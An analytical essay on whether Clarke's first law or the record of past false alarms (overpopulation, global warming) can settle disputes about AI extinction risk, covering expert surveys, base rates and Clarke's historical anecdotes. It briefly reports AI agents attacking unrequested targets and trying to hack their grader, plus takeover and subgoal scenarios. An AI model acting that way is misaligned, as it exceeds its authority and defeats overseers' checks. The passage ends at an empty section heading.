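# Clarke's First Law and Past False Alarms as Arguments About AI Risk

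## Two arguments about AI warnings and the terms needed to judge them

Since about 2023, prominent AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Much of the dispute over that warning is about the technology, but some is about how often experts have been right in the past, both about what technology can do and about disaster. Two short historical arguments recur, one on each side.

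The argument in favour of the warning is based on an adage from *Profiles of the Future*, a 1962 book by the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. The adage, now known as Clarke's first law, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". The argument against the warning is based on past alarms, mainly those about overpopulation and global warming, with AI as the latest in the series.

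### The arguments in premise form

Written out, the Clarke argument has three premises:

1. Eminent scientists have repeatedly declared a technology impossible, and somebody then built it.
2. Some eminent scientists now declare that AI dangerous to humanity is impossible.
3. Declarations of impossibility are about as unreliable now as they used to be.

Conclusion: AI dangerous to humanity is probably possible.

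The past-alarms argument has the same build:

1. Experts have repeatedly warned of a catastrophe that did not arrive.
2. Some experts now warn of a catastrophe from AI.
3. Warnings of catastrophe are about as unreliable now as they used to be.

Conclusion: the warning about AI is probably false.

In both arguments, the reasoner works out how often past expert statements were wrong and applies that failure rate to a statement made today. The arguments support opposite conclusions because Clarke's cases involve experts who were too sceptical, such as those who ruled out flying machines, while the past false alarms came from experts who were too fearful. Taken at face value, the two sets of cases together show that experts make mistakes, but not whether they are too sceptical or too fearful about AI.

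The two conclusions are also compatible, though people usually present them as rivals. AI that could destroy humanity may well be possible, and the people who warn of it may still be badly wrong about how likely it is or when it will come.

Neither argument contains any facts about AI. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by a sceptic about runaway AI, opens with a scare that physicists assessed by studying the danger itself. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei in a self-sustaining reaction. Physicists at Los Alamos analysed the question and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, so they did not need to count earlier scares. Nobody has a theory of that quality for AI, which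 is probably a large part of why people turn to the historical record.

### What the warning claims, and who makes it

The best-known version of the warning is a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) among the signatories, but no leader of Meta. It also lists the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their part in inventing deep learning, the method behind current systems.

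The sentence doesn't say how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how, so people could sign it with different things in mind. The security technologist Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had been thinking of the comparison with future pandemics. Society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk, he reasoned, and he called that "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance.

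Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Over half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

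It is hard to tell whether that is a rise on earlier rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the median answer that year as 5%, or 10% on one version of the question. In the same round, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

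So the typical respondent reports a modest chance of disaster rather than predicting one. This complicates the past-alarms argument's use of the word "false", because even when a warning of a 10% danger is accurate, nine times out of ten no disaster follows.

There are reasons to treat the estimates with caution. Building AI systems does not teach anyone to forecast their effect on humanity. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that Altman, asked whether there was a 10% chance of AI-driven extinction, replied that he did not know how such an estimate could be made. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most were not concerned about an existential threat. This finding and the estimates can both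 be correct, because a researcher may write down 5% when a form asks for a percentage and otherwise give the matter little thought.

By 2026 the warnings from inside the laboratories had become more specific. In January Amodei said that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had often used exaggerated, quasi-religious language, but that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. The second was what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more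 capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Some staff went further. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar statements from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, called current risks low but estimated a 10% chance that, without proper safeguards, AI will kill all humans within ten years.

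A common reply is that companies gain from making their product sound powerful. Alexander answers that independent researchers such as Hinton and Bengio are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are accurate, since a person can sincerely hold a mistaken belief for thirteen years. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, questions their accuracy, arguing that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This resembles the past-alarms argument but relies on the AI field's own record.

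### Four claims inside one warning

The full warning consists of four separate claims: that AI more capable than people is possible, that it is near, that it is dangerous, and that the danger is extinction. People can accept the first one, two or three claims without accepting the rest, and some do.

Possibility is the least contested of the four. The Idle Words talk lists the premises of the case for runaway AI, starting with the existence of thinking minds. If matter can think in a brain, it is hard to see why it could not think elsewhere, and this reasoning does not depend on the track record of elderly scientists. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and rejects their fears, disputed nearness and danger rather than possibility. He said in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented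 the turbojet yet, he said, and engineers later made it very reliable (Fortune, 2023).

Much of the argument is now about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Amodei suggested in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away, as Semafor reported. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this reasoning would make every prediction of an invention baseless, since nobody can say how to make something before it is invented. Anyone in the Stone Age who could describe the wheel already knew how to make one. The objection is sound, but not knowing how to build something doesn't show that the invention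 is close, either. Clarke's law is about claims that something is impossible, so it doesn't apply to Hattiangadi's position, which rejects a date.

Researchers' answers about timing are inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the matching date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, although the two descriptions sound much alike. Researchers' views also differ by workplace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth.

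Much of what the laboratories say concerns dangers short of extinction. In a post that Scribner (2026) covered in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Altman described two ways AI could go very badly. In one, humans lose control of AI. In the other, a single person, company or country uses AI to gain enormous power over everyone else. This second outcome would be dreadful, but it would leave people alive. Amodei's scenario of a captured internet, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, also falls short of extinction.

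Even the most alarming estimates tend to combine different outcomes. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in November 2026 that there was "maybe" a 20% chance of AI ending normal life within a year. His full remark, quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), covers death, enslavement and collateral damage together. The Grace survey likewise combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question.

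The four claims need to be kept separate because their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody is certain that superhuman AI is possible, and gives a 70% chance that it is near, a 50% chance that it is dangerous if it comes, and a 10% chance that the danger, if real, is extinction. The chance that all four claims are true is then 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3.5%. At most, the Clarke argument raises the first factor to 1 and leaves the other three unchanged. A person who moves from "they said flight was impossible too" to "so AI may well kill us" has skipped those three. The past-alarms argument can lead to the opposite mistake. If earlier experts were right about a harm and wrong only that it would end civilisation, their record is a reason to lower the last factor, but not to ignore Amodei's warning about a hacked internet.

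### Base rates, reference classes and kinds of warning

In disputes like these, an alarm is a public warning, backed by some experts, that serious harm is coming unless people act. Describing a record of alarms precisely requires five more terms, and a smoke detector in a shared kitchen can illustrate them all.

- *Base rate*: how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases, before anyone considers the details of the new case. If the detector has gone off 100 times and the kitchen burned on 3 of them, the base rate of fire is 3%.
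- *Reference class*: the set of past cases to which somebody assigns a new case in order to read off a base rate. When the detector goes off at 3 a.m., a tenant can compare it with all 100 occasions or only with those at night.
- *False alarm*: an alarm whose predicted harm did not come and would not have come even if nobody had acted. Burnt toast sets off the detector.
- *Heeded warning*: an alarm followed by action that may be the reason the harm did not come. The detector goes off over a pan of smoking oil, and a tenant turns off the hob.
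- *Missed warning*: a real danger that people ignored, or acted on only after great harm. A tenant pulls out the battery and goes back to bed, and the kitchen burns.

Suppose the 100 occasions were 90 cases of toast, 7 pans caught in time and 3 fires. A tenant who counts every occasion without a fire as a false alarm would count 97, but the right number is 90, because the pans were a real danger too. Real danger therefore lay behind 10% of the alarms, more than three times the share that ended in fire. If only 4 of the 100 alarms came at night, and 3 of those were pans or fires, then the relevant figure for a night alarm is 75%. The same detector's alarms are right 3%, 10% or 75% of the time, depending on the choice of outcome and reference class. People who cite a record of alarms to argue for or against worrying about AI have to make both choices, whether or not they mention them.

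Someone in a kitchen can check whether an alarm was false by looking in the pan. Warnings about whole societies are harder to check, because nothing terrible happens after either a false alarm or a heeded warning. Telling them apart requires arguing about what people would have suffered if they had done nothing. In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, cited COVID-19 as a danger the public had not been considering and nuclear war as one that international cooperation had made less likely. The nuclear example is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about wars that did not happen.

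The AI warning raises the same difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, and if they do act, a safe 2036 will not be enough to establish whether the warnings of 2026 were false or heeded. Sceptics can fairly complain that this lets the people who raised the alarm claim credit for any outcome short of catastrophe. To deserve that credit, the people who raised the alarm would have to show how a particular measure blocked a particular harm, as the tenant can by pointing to the hob.

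## Clarke's first law: the anecdotes behind it and what they support

Clarke wrote the essays that became *Profiles of the Future* for Playboy in 1961 and published them as a book a year later. He wanted to work out the limits of what technology could ever do, and he started with people who had misjudged them. Two chapters cover their mistakes, and the law appears in the second. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, which reprints much of that chapter, gives the original wording, in which the "distinguished but elderly" scientist is "almost certainly right" in calling something possible and "very probably wrong" in calling it impossible.

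Clarke was partly joking. He defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, and said that in other disciplines "senile decay is sometimes postponed to the forties". He added that scientists over fifty were good for nothing but board meetings. His serious claim was that knowing a field very well can make a person worse at predicting where it will go.

Clarke sorted the experts' mistakes into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common and more blameworthy. They are also easier to catch, since anyone who knows the facts can check the argument.

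### Newcomb, Bickerton and Bush

Around the time the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to a glider, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. He considered this about as completely proved as a physical fact can be. The passage appears in the long extracts from Clarke's book in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025). Newcomb allowed that some wholly new discovery might make flight possible, and even wrote a novel about antigravity, but he ruled out flight by existing means, which turned out to be enough. Cayley, Stringfellow and Chanute had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. When Newcomb heard about the Wrights, he said instead that no aeroplane could carry a passenger as well as a pilot, but one did in 1908.

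Clarke's best example is a calculation. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton set out to show that nobody could send a rocket to the moon:

1. To escape the earth's gravity, an object needs a speed of about 7 miles a second.
2. A gram of matter moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy.
3. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram.
4. So nitroglycerine could not get even itself away from the earth, let alone a load.

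The first three steps are fine. Seven miles is about 11,265 metres, so one gram moving at seven miles per second has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 63,500 joules, or roughly 15,200 calories.

Clarke found two errors. First, Bickerton equated violence with energy. Kerosene burning in liquid oxygen releases more energy per gram than nitroglycerine does, as the rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had pointed out years before. Correcting this would not have changed Bickerton's conclusion, because kerosene and oxygen also fall far short of 15,180 calories per gram. The decisive error is in step 4, where he assumes that the fuel has to escape from the earth. Only the payload does, because a rocket burns its fuel fairly close to the ground and leaves it behind. If nitroglycerine has a tenth of the energy needed, then at least ten grams of it must burn for every gram of payload that escapes.

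Ten is a minimum, because a rocket also puts energy into its exhaust. The standard rocket equation gives the ratio of starting mass to final mass as e^(v/u), where v is the speed the rocket must reach and u is the speed of the exhaust. If all the energy in nitroglycerine went into the exhaust, u would be about 3,540 metres a second and the ratio would be e^3.18, or 24. That is 23 grams of explosive per gram delivered, not counting tanks or an engine. Bickerton's numbers supported the conclusion that the rocket would have to be large and expensive, but he concluded that the trip was impossible. In 1959 the Soviet probe Lunik II hit the moon. Its rocket burned several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen to deliver half a ton.

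Vannevar Bush, who ran American military science during the Second World War, is a less clear-cut case than Clarke suggests. Bush told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead was "impossible for many years", and said he wished the American public would leave it out of their thinking. Clarke called the outcome the greatest failure of nerve in all history. By Clarke's account, the Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket needed.

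But "impossible for many years" is a forecast with a vague date, which makes it a different sort of claim from Newcomb's. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, nearly twelve years after Bush spoke, and most people would call twelve years "many". The damage came from his advice to stop thinking about such missiles, because a country may need most of those twelve years to prepare.

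### The 1936 review in *Nature*

People were making the Clarke argument long before Clarke's law existed. P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, asked readers of his 1930s book *Rockets through Space* to put aside prejudice and remember that heavier-than-air flight had once seemed impossible too. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley reviewed the book in *Nature* in March 1936 and dismissed the whole scheme as "essentially impracticable". He wrote that the analogy with aeroplanes "may be misleading" and that he believed it was misleading in this case.

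Woolley was right to be cautious about the analogy. The fact that people wrongly ruled out aeroplanes is no evidence of how much fuel it takes to leave the earth. A reviewer who accepted the analogy for rockets would also have to accept it for every other machine that experts had dismissed, including those that will never work.

His conclusion was still wrong. He saw that the history of aeroplanes could not settle the question, but he then needed to settle it from the physics of rockets, and the equations for that were already in print. Showing that an argument is bad does not refute its conclusion. In the AI dispute, neither quoting Newcomb nor objecting to the comparison shows whether AI is dangerous.

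Woolley still held this view in 1956, when he had newly arrived in England as Astronomer Royal and called space travel "utter bilge". Sputnik was launched the next year. Clarke clearly enjoyed this story, but it fits his law badly because Woolley was 29 when he wrote the review, which is not elderly even by Clarke's joke definition.

### Comte, Rutherford and Szilard

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could work out the distances and motions of stars and planets but could never learn anything about their chemical make-up. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Kirchhoff and Bunsen showed that the light from a glowing substance reveals which elements are in it. Astronomers soon used this method to find out what stars contain. Clarke took the case as a warning that something impossible by every known or foreseeable method may become easy after a discovery that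 nobody could anticipate. He did not blame Comte for failing to imagine the spectroscope.

Ernest Rutherford's mistake has played a much bigger part in arguments about AI. Rutherford had done more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, but in September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that people who expected to get useful energy out of it were talking "moonshine". His reason was that the method physicists then used, firing charged particles at atoms, took far more energy than it produced. A direct hit could release more energy than the particle carried, but nearly all the particles missed. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, Clarke argues that Rutherford went wrong because he did not allow for a reaction that could keep itself going, as a fire does.

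Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, recounts in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech the next morning, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an element releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, those two can set off two more nuclei, then four, and so on. Russell argues that because the release of atomic energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day, it is foolhardy to bet that human ingenuity will fail when the future of humanity is at stake.

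This is a good reply to anyone who treats an expert's "no" as a promise that there is plenty of time. But "essentially solved" overstates what Szilard had. He had a mechanism but no element that would make it work, and beryllium, an early candidate, was a dead end. Nobody discovered that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. Although the idea took only a day, the first chain reaction didn't run until December 1942, in Chicago, nine years later. Applying the story to AI would require knowing whether AI researchers today are where Szilard was in 1933 or where he was in 1942, which can't be learned from the story. Russell also picked an unusually fast case, since Comte's "never" took 24 years to be proved wrong.

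Szilard's 1934 patent application for the chain reaction also counts against Clarke's claim that no scientist could have predicted the nuclear reactor or the atomic bomb before fission was discovered. Rutherford's failure of imagination was avoidable, because another physicist supplied the missing idea within a day. An outsider in 1933 would have learned more by asking whether other physicists disagreed with Rutherford, and why, than by asking how eminent or old he was.

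### The cells Clarke left empty

Clarke chose all these examples because they were mistakes. A collection of mistakes shows that eminent scientists sometimes wrongly call things impossible. The law claims much more, that they are "very probably" wrong when they do. Testing that requires the cases in which they were right, and a full test of both halves of the law has four groups of cases:

| The scientist's claim | Somebody has since done it | Nobody has done it |
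|---|---|---|
| "It is possible" | Goddard and Oberth on space flight | No cases given |
| "It is impossible" | Newcomb, Bickerton, Woolley, Comte, Rutherford | Perpetual motion, in a passing remark |

The second half of the law says that a distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Clarke had found 20 famous cases of something happening after such a claim. If distinguished scientists had made 25 of these claims in all, they were wrong 80% of the time and the law holds. If they had made 2,000, they were wrong 1% of the time and the law is badly mistaken. Clarke's two chapters would be the same in both cases, because they don't count the claims that turned out to be right.

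The bottom right cell is easy to overlook because correct dismissals make dull stories, but entries for it are not hard to find. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine since, and nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that the three geometry problems cannot be solved with ruler and compass. That one resolution contains four correct dismissals, nearly as many as there are failures in the cell to the left.

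Clarke also dismissed perpetual motion. Arsov quotes him defending Edison's light bulb, which experts had mocked, as no "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion". Clarke had a degree in mathematics and physics and was 44 when the book came out, so he was an elderly scientist by his own definitions, and he was right to call perpetual motion a hopeless dream.

Perpetual motion and the moon rocket were called impossible for different reasons. A machine that does work forever without fuel would violate conservation of energy, which physicists have tested repeatedly. No law of nature ruled out flight, or finding out what stars are made of. Newcomb and Comte had considered the methods they knew and found none that would work. Bickerton thought a law of physics supported him, but he had applied it to the wrong mass. Someone faced with a new claim of impossibility can ask which sort of reason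 lies behind it, whatever the scientist's age, and this question is probably the most useful thing to take from Clarke's cases.

The cases give little reason to blame the errors on age. Newcomb was 68, Bickerton 84, Bush 55 and Rutherford 62, but Comte was 37 and Woolley 29. To show that age is the problem, Clarke would have needed to compare older scientists with younger ones judging the same proposals, and he did not.

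Cold fusion is a famous entry in the top right cell, for things that scientists called possible and nobody has managed. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had run a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Many physicists did not believe them, partly because fusion on that scale should have given off lethal numbers of neutrons. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and later that year an expert panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a new nuclear process.

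Fleischmann was 61 and a Fellow of the Royal Society. The first half of Clarke's law implies that he was almost certainly right, and the second half implies that the eminent physicists who called his result impossible were very probably wrong. On the evidence so far, both halves gave the wrong answer. Clarke seems to have kept some sympathy for the two chemists. His 1999 story "Improving the Neighbourhood", the first science fiction story to appear in *Nature*, is dedicated to Dr Pons and Dr Fleischmann in his collected stories.

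### "Possible" with no date

People who still believe in cold fusion can reply that nobody has managed it yet, and so can anyone who has ever called anything possible. In 1924, twelve years before Woolley's review, *Nature* reviewed a pioneering book on space travel by Hermann Oberth. That reviewer was more open-minded than Woolley, and wrote that one could not venture to suggest that Oberth's scheme "may not be realised before the human race becomes extinct". Nobody could ever have proved him wrong, because the scheme might still have been realised for as long as there were people alive to check.

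A claim that something is impossible, by contrast, can be refuted at any time but never finally confirmed, unless it has a proof or a well-tested law behind it. Cases in the table can therefore move only from the column for things nobody has done to the column for things somebody has. When Charles Babbage died in 1871, he had not completed his mechanical computer. A dozen years later, his biographer wrote that it would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Anyone filling in the table in 1883 would have counted Babbage as mistaken, but after the 1940s they would have counted him as right. This favours Clarke, because any count made today will miss some dismissals that will fail later. It also makes the first half of his law nearly impossible to refute.

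Clarke also judged such claims leniently. He quotes Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar who imagined a machine in which a seated man would "beat the air with his artificial wings" like a bird, and comments that everything in the passage has come true. But aeroplanes came more than six hundred years later, and they don't fly by beating their wings.

None of this bothered Clarke, who wrote in the book's introduction that it made no difference to his inquiry whether something took ten years or ten thousand: "My only concern is with what, not with when". In a 1999 foreword, he said the book was about what was possible, not what was probable, and still less what was desirable.

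Another problem with the law is that its verdict barely depends on what the scientist says, which makes the scientist's opinion of little use. If an elderly scientist says that something is possible, the law implies that it is almost certainly possible. If the scientist says that it is impossible, the law implies that it is very probably possible. Clarke's second chapter lists old dreams that include flying machines and spaceships but also levitation, telepathy and talking to the dead. Some of these, he wrote, may be impossible, "But which?" His law doesn't help to answer that question, because it implies that telepathy is very probably possible whenever a distinguished scientist dismisses it.

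### Asimov's corollary

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science fiction writer, proposed an exception to Clarke's first law in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in February 1977. He wrote that when the lay public rallies round an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, and supports it "with great fervour and emotion", the scientists are "then, after all, probably right".

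The corollary does better than the law on cold fusion, which had many excited supporters outside physics. The Utah legislature voted millions of dollars for it within weeks. The corollary is also plausible because ideas that people want to be true, such as free energy or messages from the dead, can win a large following with little evidence. But neither Asimov's corollary nor Clarke's law comes with the data needed to test it. Testing the corollary would require a count of the popular ideas that scientists denounced and that turned out to be correct.

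Asimov's corollary might seem to favour the sceptics about AI risk. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun thinks the warnings are terrifying the public, and agrees that the public is terrified. LeCun is an eminent scientist denouncing an idea that many ordinary people hold with strong emotion, so by the corollary he is probably right.

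Asimov's corollary was meant for disputes between scientists and the public, though, and scientists are on both sides of this one. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. People are also afraid that AI is dangerous, which is different from wanting it to be true. And using both rules makes the verdict on LeCun depend on public opinion. He was probably wrong under Clarke's law while few people were worried about AI, and probably right under Asimov's corollary once they became frightened, even if nothing about AI had changed.

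### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton (78), LeCun (66) and Bengio (62), who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, are the obvious people to test the law on. All three are elderly by Clarke's standard. Applied hastily, the law implies that Hinton is almost certainly right when he says AI may wipe out humanity, and that LeCun is very probably wrong when he says it can't.

Applying Clarke's law to LeCun requires knowing what he has called impossible. In 2023 he accepted that AI would surpass human intelligence, though he thought it would take years if not decades. But he called the idea that such an AI would escape human control "preposterously ridiculous", as Mogg reports in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He argued that it would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system they knew to be unsafe.

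That year, LeCun also called a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in a very short time, "utterly impossible". The remark comes up in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* (2023), where one commenter, who also found the most extreme version hard to believe, objected that even this was "very unlikely but possible". LeCun made a similar claim in Seoul in October 2026, arguing that AI develops gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superpowers cannot suddenly appear and rule over humanity, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

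LeCun has been less absolute about catastrophe in general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He also told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but that describes how he feels and is consistent with any sufficiently low probability. So he mostly uses "impossible" for a sudden takeover. Even if Clarke's law were reliable, it would refute only that part of his view, and people could also lose control of AI slowly.

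Other sceptics, like Bush, limit their denial to a period of time. At a public debate in 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity will "absolutely not happen in the foreseeable future", in the paraphrase of a critical write-up called *Munk AI debate*. She did not say how many years that was. *Munk AI debate* objects that the debate was supposed to be about whether AI is an existential threat, and that timing doesn't settle this. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. The objection is fair as far as the word "threat" goes, but the date still affects how urgently anyone should act.

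Hinton and LeCun have little left to dispute about whether AI could wipe out humanity, which is the question Clarke's law addresses. Hinton said in 2023 that this was "not inconceivable", which is about as weak as a claim of possibility can be. In September 2026 he described a way it might happen even without a malicious human. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". The law gives a reason to prefer Hinton's view only if LeCun denies that this could ever happen, and LeCun's claim that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" still allows that it could.

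The law supports the opposite side equally well. LeCun says it is possible to build powerful AI and keep it under control, so by the law he is almost certainly right. Hinton agrees that it is possible. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios, which comes close to saying that survival is impossible. If that counts as a declaration of impossibility, he is very probably wrong by the same law. Anyone who uses the law to argue for alarm has to choose the question "Can AI destroy us?" over "Can people make AI safe?", though the law supports an equally confident yes to both.

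Hinton's own argument for caution depends on how likely human extinction from AI is, not just on whether it is possible. He estimates a 10% to 20% chance of it within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered, as Constantin reports, that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. That is true, but people would refuse because the chance is as high as 10%, since they board buses every day even though any bus may crash. Clarke's law is about what is possible, so it cannot supply that probability.

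It is not clear that Hinton can either. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", so he and Huang roughly agree on how scientific the number is. According to a Chinese account of his September BBC interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he said that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, but also that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1%.

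His dates have moved as well. In the same interview he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that in June he still gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. A scientist can reasonably revise a date when the technology moves faster than expected. But at every stage, Clarke's law would have implied that Hinton was almost certainly right that the danger was possible, however far off it was.

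How much harm AI would do is a separate question, and here the three disagree about events that have already happened. According to 董's Chinese summary in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Bengio wrote in September 2026 that today's systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways, and that recent incidents showed them planning over days or weeks. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the same summer's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run AI systems to isolate them. Logs of the agents' instructions and actions can help decide between these two accounts in a way that neither man's eminence can.

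Clarke also predicted that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice, whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough". This fits the building of superhuman AI quite well, since several of the world's richest companies badly want it, but not human extinction, which hardly anyone wants and which, in Hinton's account, would be a side effect of some other goal. Engineers got to the moon because they kept trying after every failure. With AI, the engineers who keep trying are also the ones who want to prevent the disaster, and the outcome depends on whether their methods of control work before they need them.

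## Case history: the population alarm

Overpopulation is probably the best known of the past alarms that people hold against AI warnings, largely because of *The Population Bomb*, which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published in 1968. He wrote it with his wife Anne, though the publisher put only his name on it. The book opened by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In later editions Ehrlich changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s".

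Ehrlich made other checkable forecasts. He did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. According to Defant's *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (2026), he warned in a 1970 television appearance that the planet would lose its capacity to sustain humanity within about 15 years. He also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* reports this as a claim that England would probably end. But even money means a 50% chance, so England's survival counts against him much less than the absence of the famines he predicted.

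Many specialists shared Ehrlich's fears. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul had published *Famine 1975!* a year earlier. India's monsoon had failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and the country relied on American wheat. A reader in 1968 had good reason to take the warning seriously.

### What happened to deaths, food and births

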